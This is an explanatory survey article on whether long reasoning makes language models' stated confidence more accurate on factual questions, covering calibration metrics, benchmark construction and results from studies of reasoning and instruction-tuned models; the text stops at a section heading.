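# Whether explicit reasoning improves the accuracy of a language model's stated confidence on factual questions

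## What stated confidence is and how it is scored

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives in words or numbers along with an answer. For example, a model asked where a minor painter was born might name a town and add that it is 90% sure. That figure can only be tested over many questions, because even a well-judged 90% is wrong one time in ten. If nine in ten of the answers given at 90% are right, the figure is useful to a reader who cannot check the town, but if only one in ten is right, the reader would be better off without it.

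Researchers call the confidence a model states as a number "verbalized confidence". A model is calibrated if this number matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Language models usually overstate their confidence. In 2025 several groups tested whether models that reason at length before answering state their confidence more accurately, and their results seem to conflict. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that they do, even on simple factual questions. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that on factual questions the smaller reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones. The results differ partly because the two groups scored confidence differently and asked different questions.

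### Other measures of a model's confidence

Researchers can get a model's stated confidence just by asking for it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked for a best guess and a score from 0% to 100%. Yoon and colleagues told the model to pick one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Both methods work on any model that accepts questions, and a single reply can be enough.

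A model also has a confidence that it does not put into words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string, not the probability that the answer is true. For example, a model that would write "Algiers" half the time and "Algiers, Algeria" the other half splits its probability between two wordings of the same fact. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that the makers of the leading closed reasoning models generally do not release token probabilities. They also note that these probabilities can be well calibrated after the first round of training on raw text, but that later training on human ratings tends to worsen their calibration.

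A third approach is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, with random variation switched on, and used the share of runs that gave the most frequent answer as the measure of confidence. Accuracy rose with that share. However, this method required 100 replies per question instead of one, and agreement can mislead because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every run.

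These three numbers can differ. A model could name the same town in 40 runs out of 100 and still write "90%" each time. Only the written 90% is stated confidence, and it is usually the only one an ordinary user sees.

### The scores

Let n be the number of answers. For answer i, let cᵢ be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let the outcome yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

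To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, typically ten bins of equal width. In each bin m the researcher compares the share of right answers, accₘ, with the average stated confidence, confₘ. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers nₘ that it holds:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

The best possible ECE is zero, and the score is easy to read because it is in the same units as confidence. But a model can have a perfect ECE without helping its user tell which answers to doubt, for example by getting 72% of its answers right and attaching "72%" to every one. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide a single very bad bin, so Mei and colleagues also report the worst bin's gap, called the maximum calibration error. ECE also depends on where the bins are placed, so Zeng and colleagues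 add a variant in which every bin holds the same number of answers. Small differences in ECE may be due to chance. With 1,000 questions spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.03.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has probability p of being right, a model that states confidence c has an expected penalty of p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This simplifies to (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c equals p. The first term is the penalty for misstating the probability. The second does not depend on the stated confidence, and it is largest for answers that are right about half the time. A single Brier score combines the two, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a model misjudged its chances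 or faced questions on which its chances were close to even.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", concerns only the order of the confidences. With R right answers and W wrong ones there are R · W ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ · tied pairs) / (R · W)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer came with more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. The score depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model that states 99% for each right answer and 98% for each wrong one scores 1, even though all of its 98% answers are false.

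### A model that always gives 80%

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer. If it answers 72% of the questions correctly, ECE is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08, because all its answers fall into one bin, and the Brier score is 0.72 × 0.2² + 0.28 × 0.8² = 0.208. If it answers only 7% of a harder set correctly, ECE rises to 0.73 and the Brier score to 0.598. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied.

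| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 80% | 72% | 0.08 | 0.208 | 0.5 |
| always 80% | 7% | 0.73 | 0.598 | 0.5 |
| always 72% | 72% | 0 | 0.202 | 0.5 |
| always 7% | 7% | 0 | 0.065 | 0.5 |

This model behaved the same way on both sets of questions, and its confidence did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones on either. Yet a reader going by ECE would call it well calibrated on the first set and wildly overconfident on the second.

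The two accuracies are realistic. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B correctly answered 72.7% of one question set in a 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues and 7.28% of another in a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues.

ECE therefore depends on how hard the questions are, so a model's ECE on one question set is a poor guide to its ECE on another. Comparing two models on the same questions is safer, but if both overconfidently claim 80%, the more accurate one still gets a lower ECE. The Brier score also depends on difficulty, as the last two rows of the table show. In both rows, the model's stated confidence equals its average accuracy, but the model facing nearly hopeless questions scores far better because it is easy to predict correctly that those answers will be wrong.

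### Working back from ECE to mean confidence

Papers often publish accuracy and ECE but leave out the average confidence. A short inequality puts limits on the missing number:

|mean confidence − accuracy| = |Σₘ (nₘ / n)(confₘ − accₘ)| ≤ Σₘ (nₘ / n) |confₘ − accₘ| = ECE

The first step holds because the bin averages, weighted by bin size, add up to the overall averages. The second holds because gaps of opposite sign cancel in a plain sum but not in a sum of absolute values. So the distance between mean stated confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, and it equals ECE when the gaps all have the same sign.

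If a model states 90% confidence on half of its answers and 50% on the other half, and is right 70% of the time in each half, its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. The overconfidence in one bin and the underconfidence in the other cancel in the mean but not in the ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy. For such a model, an accuracy of 10% and an ECE of 0.60 imply a mean confidence of 70%, apart from rounding. If the direction of the errors is unknown, the same figures imply only that the mean was at most 70%.

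The inequality also sets a minimum ECE for a model that never states less than 50% confidence. Its mean confidence must be at least 50%. If it answers 7% of the questions correctly, its ECE must be at least 0.43, however well it ranks its answers by confidence.

A model's mean confidence can be estimated from its accuracy and ECE only if both are computed over the same answers. For factual questions, Zeng and colleagues computed ECE only over those that a model attempted, leaving out replies such as "I don't know". In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of all questions correctly but 44.5% of those it attempted. Combining the first figure with an ECE computed over attempted questions would make the estimate of the model's mean confidence almost 16 points too low.

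### The kinds of model

An instruction-tuned model is an ordinary chatbot. Its developers train it first on raw text, then on example requests with good replies, and usually adjust it further so that people prefer its answers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 are the examples in Zeng and colleagues' study. Such a model can write out a few steps of reasoning if a user asks, but its developers did not train it to reason at length before every answer.

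A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known early examples. The text is distinctive for its length and for what Yoon and colleagues call slow thinking, in which the model considers alternatives, checks itself and backtracks. In one of their examples, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had to name the country whose highest order is the Order of the Elephant. It proposed Denmark, considered other countries, noted that Britain's and Canada's orders have different names, tried Sweden and Norway, and returned to Denmark.

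Developers of full-size reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rewards those that end in the right answer, and training makes similar attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, learned to reason largely this way. Rewarding only the final answer does not directly train the model to state its confidence accurately.

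Distillation is a cheaper method, in which developers fine-tune a smaller model on text written by a larger one. The R1-Distill-Qwen models were trained on 800,000 examples from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, 600,000 of which were long chains of reasoning. A distilled model picks up the larger model's way of reasoning, but most of the facts it can recall presumably still come from its own earlier training on raw text. Developers can then apply reinforcement learning to the distilled model, as the makers of Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview did.

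### The question sets

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collects about 96,000 questions, with answers, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. For example, one question is which acclaimed 1961 commando film drew on the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). The questions often contain several clues. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles.

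NonambigQA is drawn from questions that people typed into Google. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) examined a collection of these in *AmbigQA* and found that more than half had more than one defensible answer. For instance, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 November 2001 counting its London premiere, or on 16 November counting its general release. Such ambiguity would spoil a test of calibration, because a model could be justifiably sure of one date and be marked wrong for not giving the other. NonambigQA keeps only the unambiguous questions. Yoon and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of the two sets because reasoning does little to improve accuracy on such questions. Reasoning and instruction-tuned models therefore score about equally, and a difference in calibration is unlikely to be a by-product of a difference in accuracy.

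*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions divided equally among facts that never change, facts that change slowly, facts that change within a year, and false premises. One false-premise question asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. The researchers promised to update the answers regularly. A model without web access can get some questions wrong because the world has changed since its training, regardless of how rare the subject is.

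SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is much harder than TriviaQA. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Paid trainers wrote each question, looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and it stayed in the dataset only if the two answers agreed. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty. An automatic grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, but a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model expresses doubt about it.

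Selecting questions that a model has answered wrongly affects any later test of calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If only the 20 questions it got wrong are kept, the model looks very overconfident, with 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. SimpleQA's filter was milder, since it kept a question if at least one of four replies was wrong, and it used only OpenAI's models. But models from different companies tend to get similar questions wrong. Wei and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's Claude models as a check, and all of them got less than 30% right. The filter probably causes some of the overconfidence that researchers measure on SimpleQA.

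A rare-entity question is one about a person, place or work that seldom appears in training text, like the painter at the start. SimpleQA is a reasonable stand-in for such questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which cuts the set down to 1,000 cleaner questions, describes the original as asking mostly for niche or "tail" knowledge. It also reports wrong labels and much repetition in the original, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. But neither SimpleQA nor *SimpleQA Verified* sorts its questions by how often their subjects appear in text. One question asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Another asks on what day the album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold, and its singer, Carrie Underwood, is famous and appears often in training text. An average over SimpleQA therefore mixes obscure people with obscure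 details about famous ones, and a model may well be more overconfident on one kind of question than on the other.

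## 2022 to 2024: asking models to reason and to rate themselves

Before the first reasoning models, researchers got ordinary language models to reason by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the question. Their tests up to 2024 suggested that models overstate their confidence, that larger models do this less, and that step-by-step prompts help with calculation far more than with facts. Most of these findings have held, but later work has qualified the one about facts.

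### Models grading their own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly versions trained only on raw text. The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False. They measured the probability the model gave to (A), which they called P(True). This is a token probability, not stated confidence, because the model never writes a number.

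Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and the larger models nearly always did better. Showing a model five of its own answers to the same question before asking whether one of them was true also helped. For a question about the third US president, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. The list helped more with short answers than with long ones such as computer programs.

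Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA. When trained only on trivia, it scored 0.61 on a test of supplying the last word of a passage. The group had first tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gains. Their results are therefore evidence that a model contains information about its own accuracy, but they don't show that it can express that information in words.

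Later work has partly confirmed the main result. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of models in conversation, again found that P(True) ranks right answers well. However, P(True) barely changed when the model was asked the same question again or met with agreement, and changed mainly in response to a contradicting answer. The advantage of larger models may depend on the measure. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) grouped a model's answers by meaning and examined how well their spread matched its accuracy. Models trained only on raw text were well calibrated on this measure even below one billion parameters, but later training and step-by-step reasoning could both worsen their calibration.

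### Asking for the number

Kadavath and colleagues had also found that training on human ratings distorted a model's token probabilities, although a single fixed adjustment largely repaired them. The chatbots most people used had gone through such training, and their makers often withheld token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore examined whether these chatbots could simply state a probability. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from the science-exam set SciQ, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

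For comparison, they measured agreement among ten answers to each question. These are ChatGPT's calibration errors:

| How the researchers obtained the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess and its probability in one reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses and their probabilities in one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
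| A guess, then its probability in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| An explanation and a guess, then the probability in a second reply | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so their values may not be comparable with those in later papers. When ChatGPT gave a probability together with its guess, the stated probability had a lower error than agreement among answers on all three datasets. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, with an error on TriviaQA of 0.024 for the stated probability and 0.078 for agreement. The stated probability did worse in some cases, such as Claude 1 on SciQ.

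Asking for several guesses often helped more. Tian and colleagues took the idea from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before answering. Step-by-step reasoning helped much less. The last two rows differ only in the explanation, which lowered the error by 0.01 to 0.02, and the researchers concluded that reasoning did not noticeably improve the results. Moving the reasoning to just before the probability did not help either. But their prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, so this is a weak test of the long reasoning that later models produce.

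The advantage of stated probabilities has not held for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. It also reports that a measure based on token probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better.

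More evidence supports considering alternatives. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had GPT-4.1 give a confidence for its own SimpleQA answer and for each of ten rival answers it had made up. These confidences tended to add up to more when its own answer was wrong. A model that gives high confidence to many incompatible answers probably lacks the fact, which may not show in its confidence in a single answer.

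### Why step-by-step prompts lowered the error

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found more overconfidence than Tian and colleagues had on trivia. They tested five models, from the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna to GPT-4, on eight sets of questions about arithmetic, dates, counting, sport, law, ethics and general reasoning. None of these sets tests open-ended recall of a fact. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and even GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.63. Telling a model that it was "a cautious GPT" instead of "a confident GPT" made almost no difference.

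A step-by-step prompt seemed to help a great deal on some datasets. The table gives GPT-3.5's results without and with the prompt. The last column estimates mean confidence as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes the model is overconfident in every bin.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 28% → 80.3% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 94% → 90% |
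| Dates | 47% → 73.2% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.57 | 95% → 96% |
| Yes/no reasoning (StrategyQA) | 65.8% → 67.9% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 92% → 90% |
| Professional law | 45.5% → 51.7% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 90% → 89% |
| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 90% → 91% |

The last column hardly changes, so GPT-3.5 apparently stated about 90% confidence with or without reasoning. Its ECE fell on arithmetic because far more of its answers were right. On business ethics, accuracy fell by six points and ECE rose by seven. Xiong and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the stated confidences, which stayed between 80% and 100%. In their clearest example, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the arithmetic problems correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

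Agreement among a model's answers to the same question picked out errors better than its stated confidence did. With five step-by-step answers per question, GPT-3.5's AUROC on arithmetic was 0.93 for agreement and 0.55 for stated confidence. The gap was smaller on law, at 0.66 and 0.52.

The 2026 results for small models confirm the overconfidence that Xiong and colleagues measured. Their finding that confidence ranked answers poorly after reasoning may be less general. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after answering, using 1,800 samples in each subject area. Confidence stated afterwards was usually a little better calibrated. The largest gains were in mathematics, where AUROC also rose substantially, so working through a problem does seem to give newer models some information about their accuracy.

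### Recalling a fact and working something out

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, examined where step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, average performance was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without it.

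They then ran 14 models on 20 question sets they chose. With explicit reasoning, average accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% in mathematics, but only from 73.3% to 77.5% on knowledge questions. Much of that smaller gain came from calculation. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

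The difference makes sense because a calculation can be split into easier parts, and the model can use the written result of each part in later steps. To multiply 37 by 48, it can write down 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296, then add the results to get 1,776. A minor painter's birthplace can't be worked out from other facts this way, so if the model learned nothing about it in training, further steps cannot derive it.

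But a model can fail to recall a fact it has learned. Sprague and colleagues could not test this well, because all their knowledge sets were multiple choice and the model could already see the right answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps a model recall single facts that it could otherwise hardly ever produce. Writing more text gives the model more computation, regardless of its content, and related facts in that text can prompt the right answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that a model that answers wrongly may still have the fact, with the right answer among its improbable outputs. Reinforcement learning could make such answers reliable without adding new knowledge. The broad contrast between mathematics and knowledge found in 2024 therefore still holds, but it is too strong to claim that reasoning cannot help recall.

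Reasoning could make a model's stated confidence more accurate even if it never improved recall. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 factual questions right and states 90% every time, which gives an ECE of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.5. Then suppose it reasons first and gives the same answers. On 50 questions its reasoning keeps returning to one candidate, so it states 75%, and 35 of those answers are right. On the other 50 its reasoning switches between candidates, so it states 25%, and five of those answers are right. Accuracy is still 40%, but ECE has fallen to 0.10 and AUROC has risen to 0.81.

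Reasoning could also make calibration worse. If the model used the extra text to argue for its first guess and then stated 100% every time, its ECE would rise to 0.60. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. Sprague and colleagues list stated confidence among the few areas outside mathematics and logic where reasoning helps, but they base this on the study by Xiong and colleagues, in which most of the improvement came from higher accuracy.

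### The first reasoning models on SimpleQA

In September 2024 OpenAI released the reasoning models o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Two months later Wei and colleagues published results for both on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, alongside results for the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
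| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.6% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.7% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 11.3% |

(The paper prints 38.0% for GPT-4o in the last column, but its other figures give 38.6%.)

o1-preview gave more right answers than GPT-4o and declined more often, so its share of wrong answers was almost 13 percentage points lower. Some of this lead may be because the trainers selected questions that earlier OpenAI models had answered wrong, and GPT-4o may share more of those models' errors than o1-preview does.

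The two mini models answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but o1-mini declined more than a quarter of them and GPT-4o-mini declined almost none. Nearly all the extra refusals replaced wrong answers, since o1-mini's share of wrong answers was 27.1 points lower and its share of right answers only 0.5 points lower. If o1-mini had declined questions at random and matched GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the rest, it would have got about 6% right instead of 8.1%. It was still wrong on almost nine in ten of the questions it attempted.

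This difference barely affects the paper's main score, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the share correct overall and the share correct among attempted questions. The F-score is 9.4 for o1-mini and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Wei and colleagues also suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, o1-mini would score −55.3 per 100 questions and GPT-4o-mini −81.9.

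To measure stated confidence, the researchers used their separate best-guess prompt and plotted accuracy against confidence in 15 bins. Accuracy rose with confidence, but all four models were consistently overconfident. By this measure, o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4o-mini.

The paper gives no ECE, and its text does not rank o1-preview against GPT-4o on stated confidence. It ranks o1-preview first on the other measure, agreement among 100 answers, where the frequency of its answers roughly matched their accuracy. Users do not see this measure, and it is separate from the confidence o1-preview states, so the result does not establish that reasoning improved the stated confidence.

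The gap between the large and mini models also appears in the pair that was not trained to reason, so the plots do not show that reasoning makes small models overconfident. Low accuracy could explain much of the gap, because both mini models got only about one in ten attempted answers right. Asking for a "best guess" may also have led o1-mini to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

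Newer models still struggled with hard factual questions. In September 2025, Haas and colleagues reported that the best F-score on their cleaned version of SimpleQA was 55.6, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tendency to decline questions did not carry over to all later reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions rarely declined when researchers tested them in April 2025.

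## April 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions on rare facts

In 2024, OpenAI tested its own reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. In April 2025, Zeng and colleagues used the same questions to test DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller reasoning models, in a study published at EMNLP that November. Compared with ordinary chatbots built on the same base models, DeepSeek-R1 stated its confidence more accurately and the distilled models less accurately.

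### The models and the prompts

The study compares models that share a base model but differ in their later training. DeepSeek-R1 and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 both come from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. At 32 billion parameters, it compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and with Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which adds reinforcement learning to distillation. The 14-billion-parameter models are Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and DeepCoder-14B, which was distilled and then trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems.

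For factual questions, the main prompt told the model to reason step by step "if helpful" and to give its best guess with a confidence from 0% to 100%. The instruction-tuned models could therefore also reason, so the study compares models trained to reason at length with models that only had the option to reason.

Zeng and colleagues also tried two variations. In one, they asked for a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 instead of a percentage. In the other, which they call self-reflection, they had the model answer without stating its confidence, then showed it the question and its solution and asked how confident it was. An automatic grader marked the answers, as in the original SimpleQA study, and nobody checked its marks by hand.

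Every prompt that asked for a confidence included an example of the required format, always with a confidence of 80% or 0.8. Models may copy such a number. Most of the average confidences calculated below fall between 68% and 82%, so the example may have had some influence, but the study had no prompts with a different number to measure this.

### Better on mathematics, worse on facts

The table gives the ECE with the percentage prompt. AIME is a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

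| Model | SimpleQA | FreshQA | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.515 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.354 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.324 | 0.301 | 0.136 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.623 | 0.438 | 0.752 | 0.411 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.702 | 0.483 | 0.240 | 0.217 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | 0.624 | 0.442 | 0.183 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.625 | 0.436 | 0.760 | 0.469 |
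| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.719 | 0.523 | 0.342 | 0.244 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 0.705 | 0.514 | 0.222 | 0.225 |

On SimpleQA, R1's ECE was 0.19 lower than V3's. Both distilled models had a higher ECE than the instruction-tuned model of the same size, by 0.08 at 32 billion parameters and 0.09 at 14 billion. The order was the same on FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts and questions with false premises, but the gaps were smaller for the DeepSeek pair and the 32-billion-parameter models.

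Every reasoning model did better than its instruction-tuned counterpart in mathematics and science, usually by a wide margin. Distillation cut the 32-billion-parameter model's ECE on AIME by about two-thirds while raising it on SimpleQA. The distilled models' better calibration in mathematics did not carry over to factual questions.

Some of the calibration gain in mathematics comes from higher accuracy, as it did when GPT-3.5 reasoned through school arithmetic. If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.752 means it solved at most a quarter of the AIME problems, which left plenty of room to improve. On obscure facts, a small model gains little accuracy, so its overconfidence remains visible.

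The result on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, falls in between. Distillation lowered the ECE from 0.446 to 0.352 at 32 billion parameters, about half the improvement on GPQA-Diamond. The improvement may be smaller because questions on so many subjects require more recall, though the study did not test this. The training text may also matter, since mathematics and programming made up about three-quarters of DeepSeek's distillation examples and factual questions were only part of the rest.

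Zeng and colleagues also examined reasoning length on the two sets of science questions. Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, and R1's confidence fell especially sharply. ECE showed no clear trend up to about 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it rose modestly for the small models and stayed low for R1. They report no matching analysis for SimpleQA.

### How much of the gap is knowledge

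R1's ECE on SimpleQA is 0.324, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's is 0.702. Part of this gap is due to accuracy rather than how the two models state their confidence, because R1 got about 30% of the questions right and the distilled model about 7%.

The paper does not separate the two effects, but adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate of each model's mean confidence:

R1: 30% + 32% ≈ 62%

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: 7% + 70% ≈ 77%

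The distilled model's accuracy is about 0.22 lower and its mean confidence about 0.15 higher, which together account for the 0.378, apart from a small remainder due to rounding.

The distilled model's ECE would still have been about 0.55 if its average stated confidence had matched R1's 62% and its accuracy had stayed the same. It would have been about 0.48 if the model had matched R1's accuracy but kept its own average stated confidence of 77%.

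The estimate assumes that accuracy and ECE cover the same answers and that each model is overconfident in every bin. The first assumption is nearly true because both models rarely declined to answer. The second probably holds for the distilled model, since almost any confidence it stated would be above 7%. It is less certain for R1, which could have been underconfident on its lowest-confidence answers. In that case, R1's mean confidence was below 62%, and confidence accounts for more than 0.15 of the gap.

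### The questions that ordinary models declined

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not attempt 2,492 of the 4,926 questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA, or about half. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did not attempt 76. OpenAI's first reasoning models, in contrast, had left more questions unattempted than its non-reasoning models.

DeepSeek built its distilled Qwen models from base models without chatbot training, so they may never have learned to decline. Zeng and colleagues checked this with two distilled models built from instruction-tuned ones. OpenThinker2-32B gave 43 "not attempted" replies, compared with 2,492 for the instruction-tuned model of its size. R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave 78, compared with 1,107 for its instruction-tuned counterpart. Fine-tuning on reasoning text apparently removes a model's existing habit of declining.

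The choice of training examples probably contributes. For the reasoning part of the distillation text, DeepSeek sampled several replies to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The distilled models were therefore trained on hundreds of thousands of long deliberations that end in an answer, and few or none that end in "I don't know".

This affects any comparison of ECE, because the study's ECE leaves out declined questions. Suppose two models each know 10 answers out of 100 and state 75% confidence in every answer they give. One declines 50 of the questions it does not know, so 10 of its 50 answers are right and its ECE is 0.55. The other attempts all 100 questions, and its ECE is 0.65. The model that declines serves its users better because it gives 50 fewer wrong answers, but its stated confidence is no more informative than the other model's.

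To deal with this, Zeng and colleagues separated the questions that both kinds of model attempted from those that only the reasoning models attempted. They appear to have pooled SimpleQA and FreshQA, because V3's ECE in this analysis, 0.496, is between its scores on the two sets. Most of the questions come from SimpleQA. The implied confidence in the table is again accuracy plus ECE.

| Model | Both attempted: accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | Only reasoning models attempted: accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
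|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 77.1% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 66.3% | 11.4% | 0.371 | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.4% | 0.591 | 76.5% | – | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.5% | 0.640 | 81.5% | 3.7% | 0.717 | 75.4% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | 17.1% | 0.600 | 77.1% | 3.2% | 0.653 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 12.5% | 0.598 | 72.3% | – | – | – |
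| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.5% | 0.692 | 79.7% | 2.4% | 0.718 | 74.2% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 10.0% | 0.684 | 78.4% | 2.8% | 0.690 | 71.8% |

R1 is the study's best evidence that training to reason can make a model's stated confidence on facts more accurate. On the same questions, R1's accuracy was 7 points higher than V3's and its mean confidence was 11 points lower, so more than half of the fall in ECE came from lower confidence rather than from knowing more.

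The distilled models, by contrast, stated higher confidence than their counterparts. The comparison is cleanest at 32 billion parameters, where both models got about 17.5% right but the distilled one's stated confidence was 5 points higher. At 14 billion parameters, the distilled model was 2 points less accurate and about 7 points more confident. The difference in refusals explains some of the 32-billion-parameter gap in overconfidence, which shrinks from 7.9 points on all of SimpleQA to 4.9 on the shared questions. It explains none of the 14-billion-parameter gap, which is 9.4 points on both sets.

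On the questions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 3.7% of the time but stated about 75% confidence. If it attempted nearly all 2,492 of them, it added about 90 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones. R1 was also usually wrong on the questions it attempted that V3 had declined, but its mean confidence was about 18 points lower there than on the shared questions. The distilled model's confidence was only about 6 points lower.

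### Whether R1 ranks its answers better

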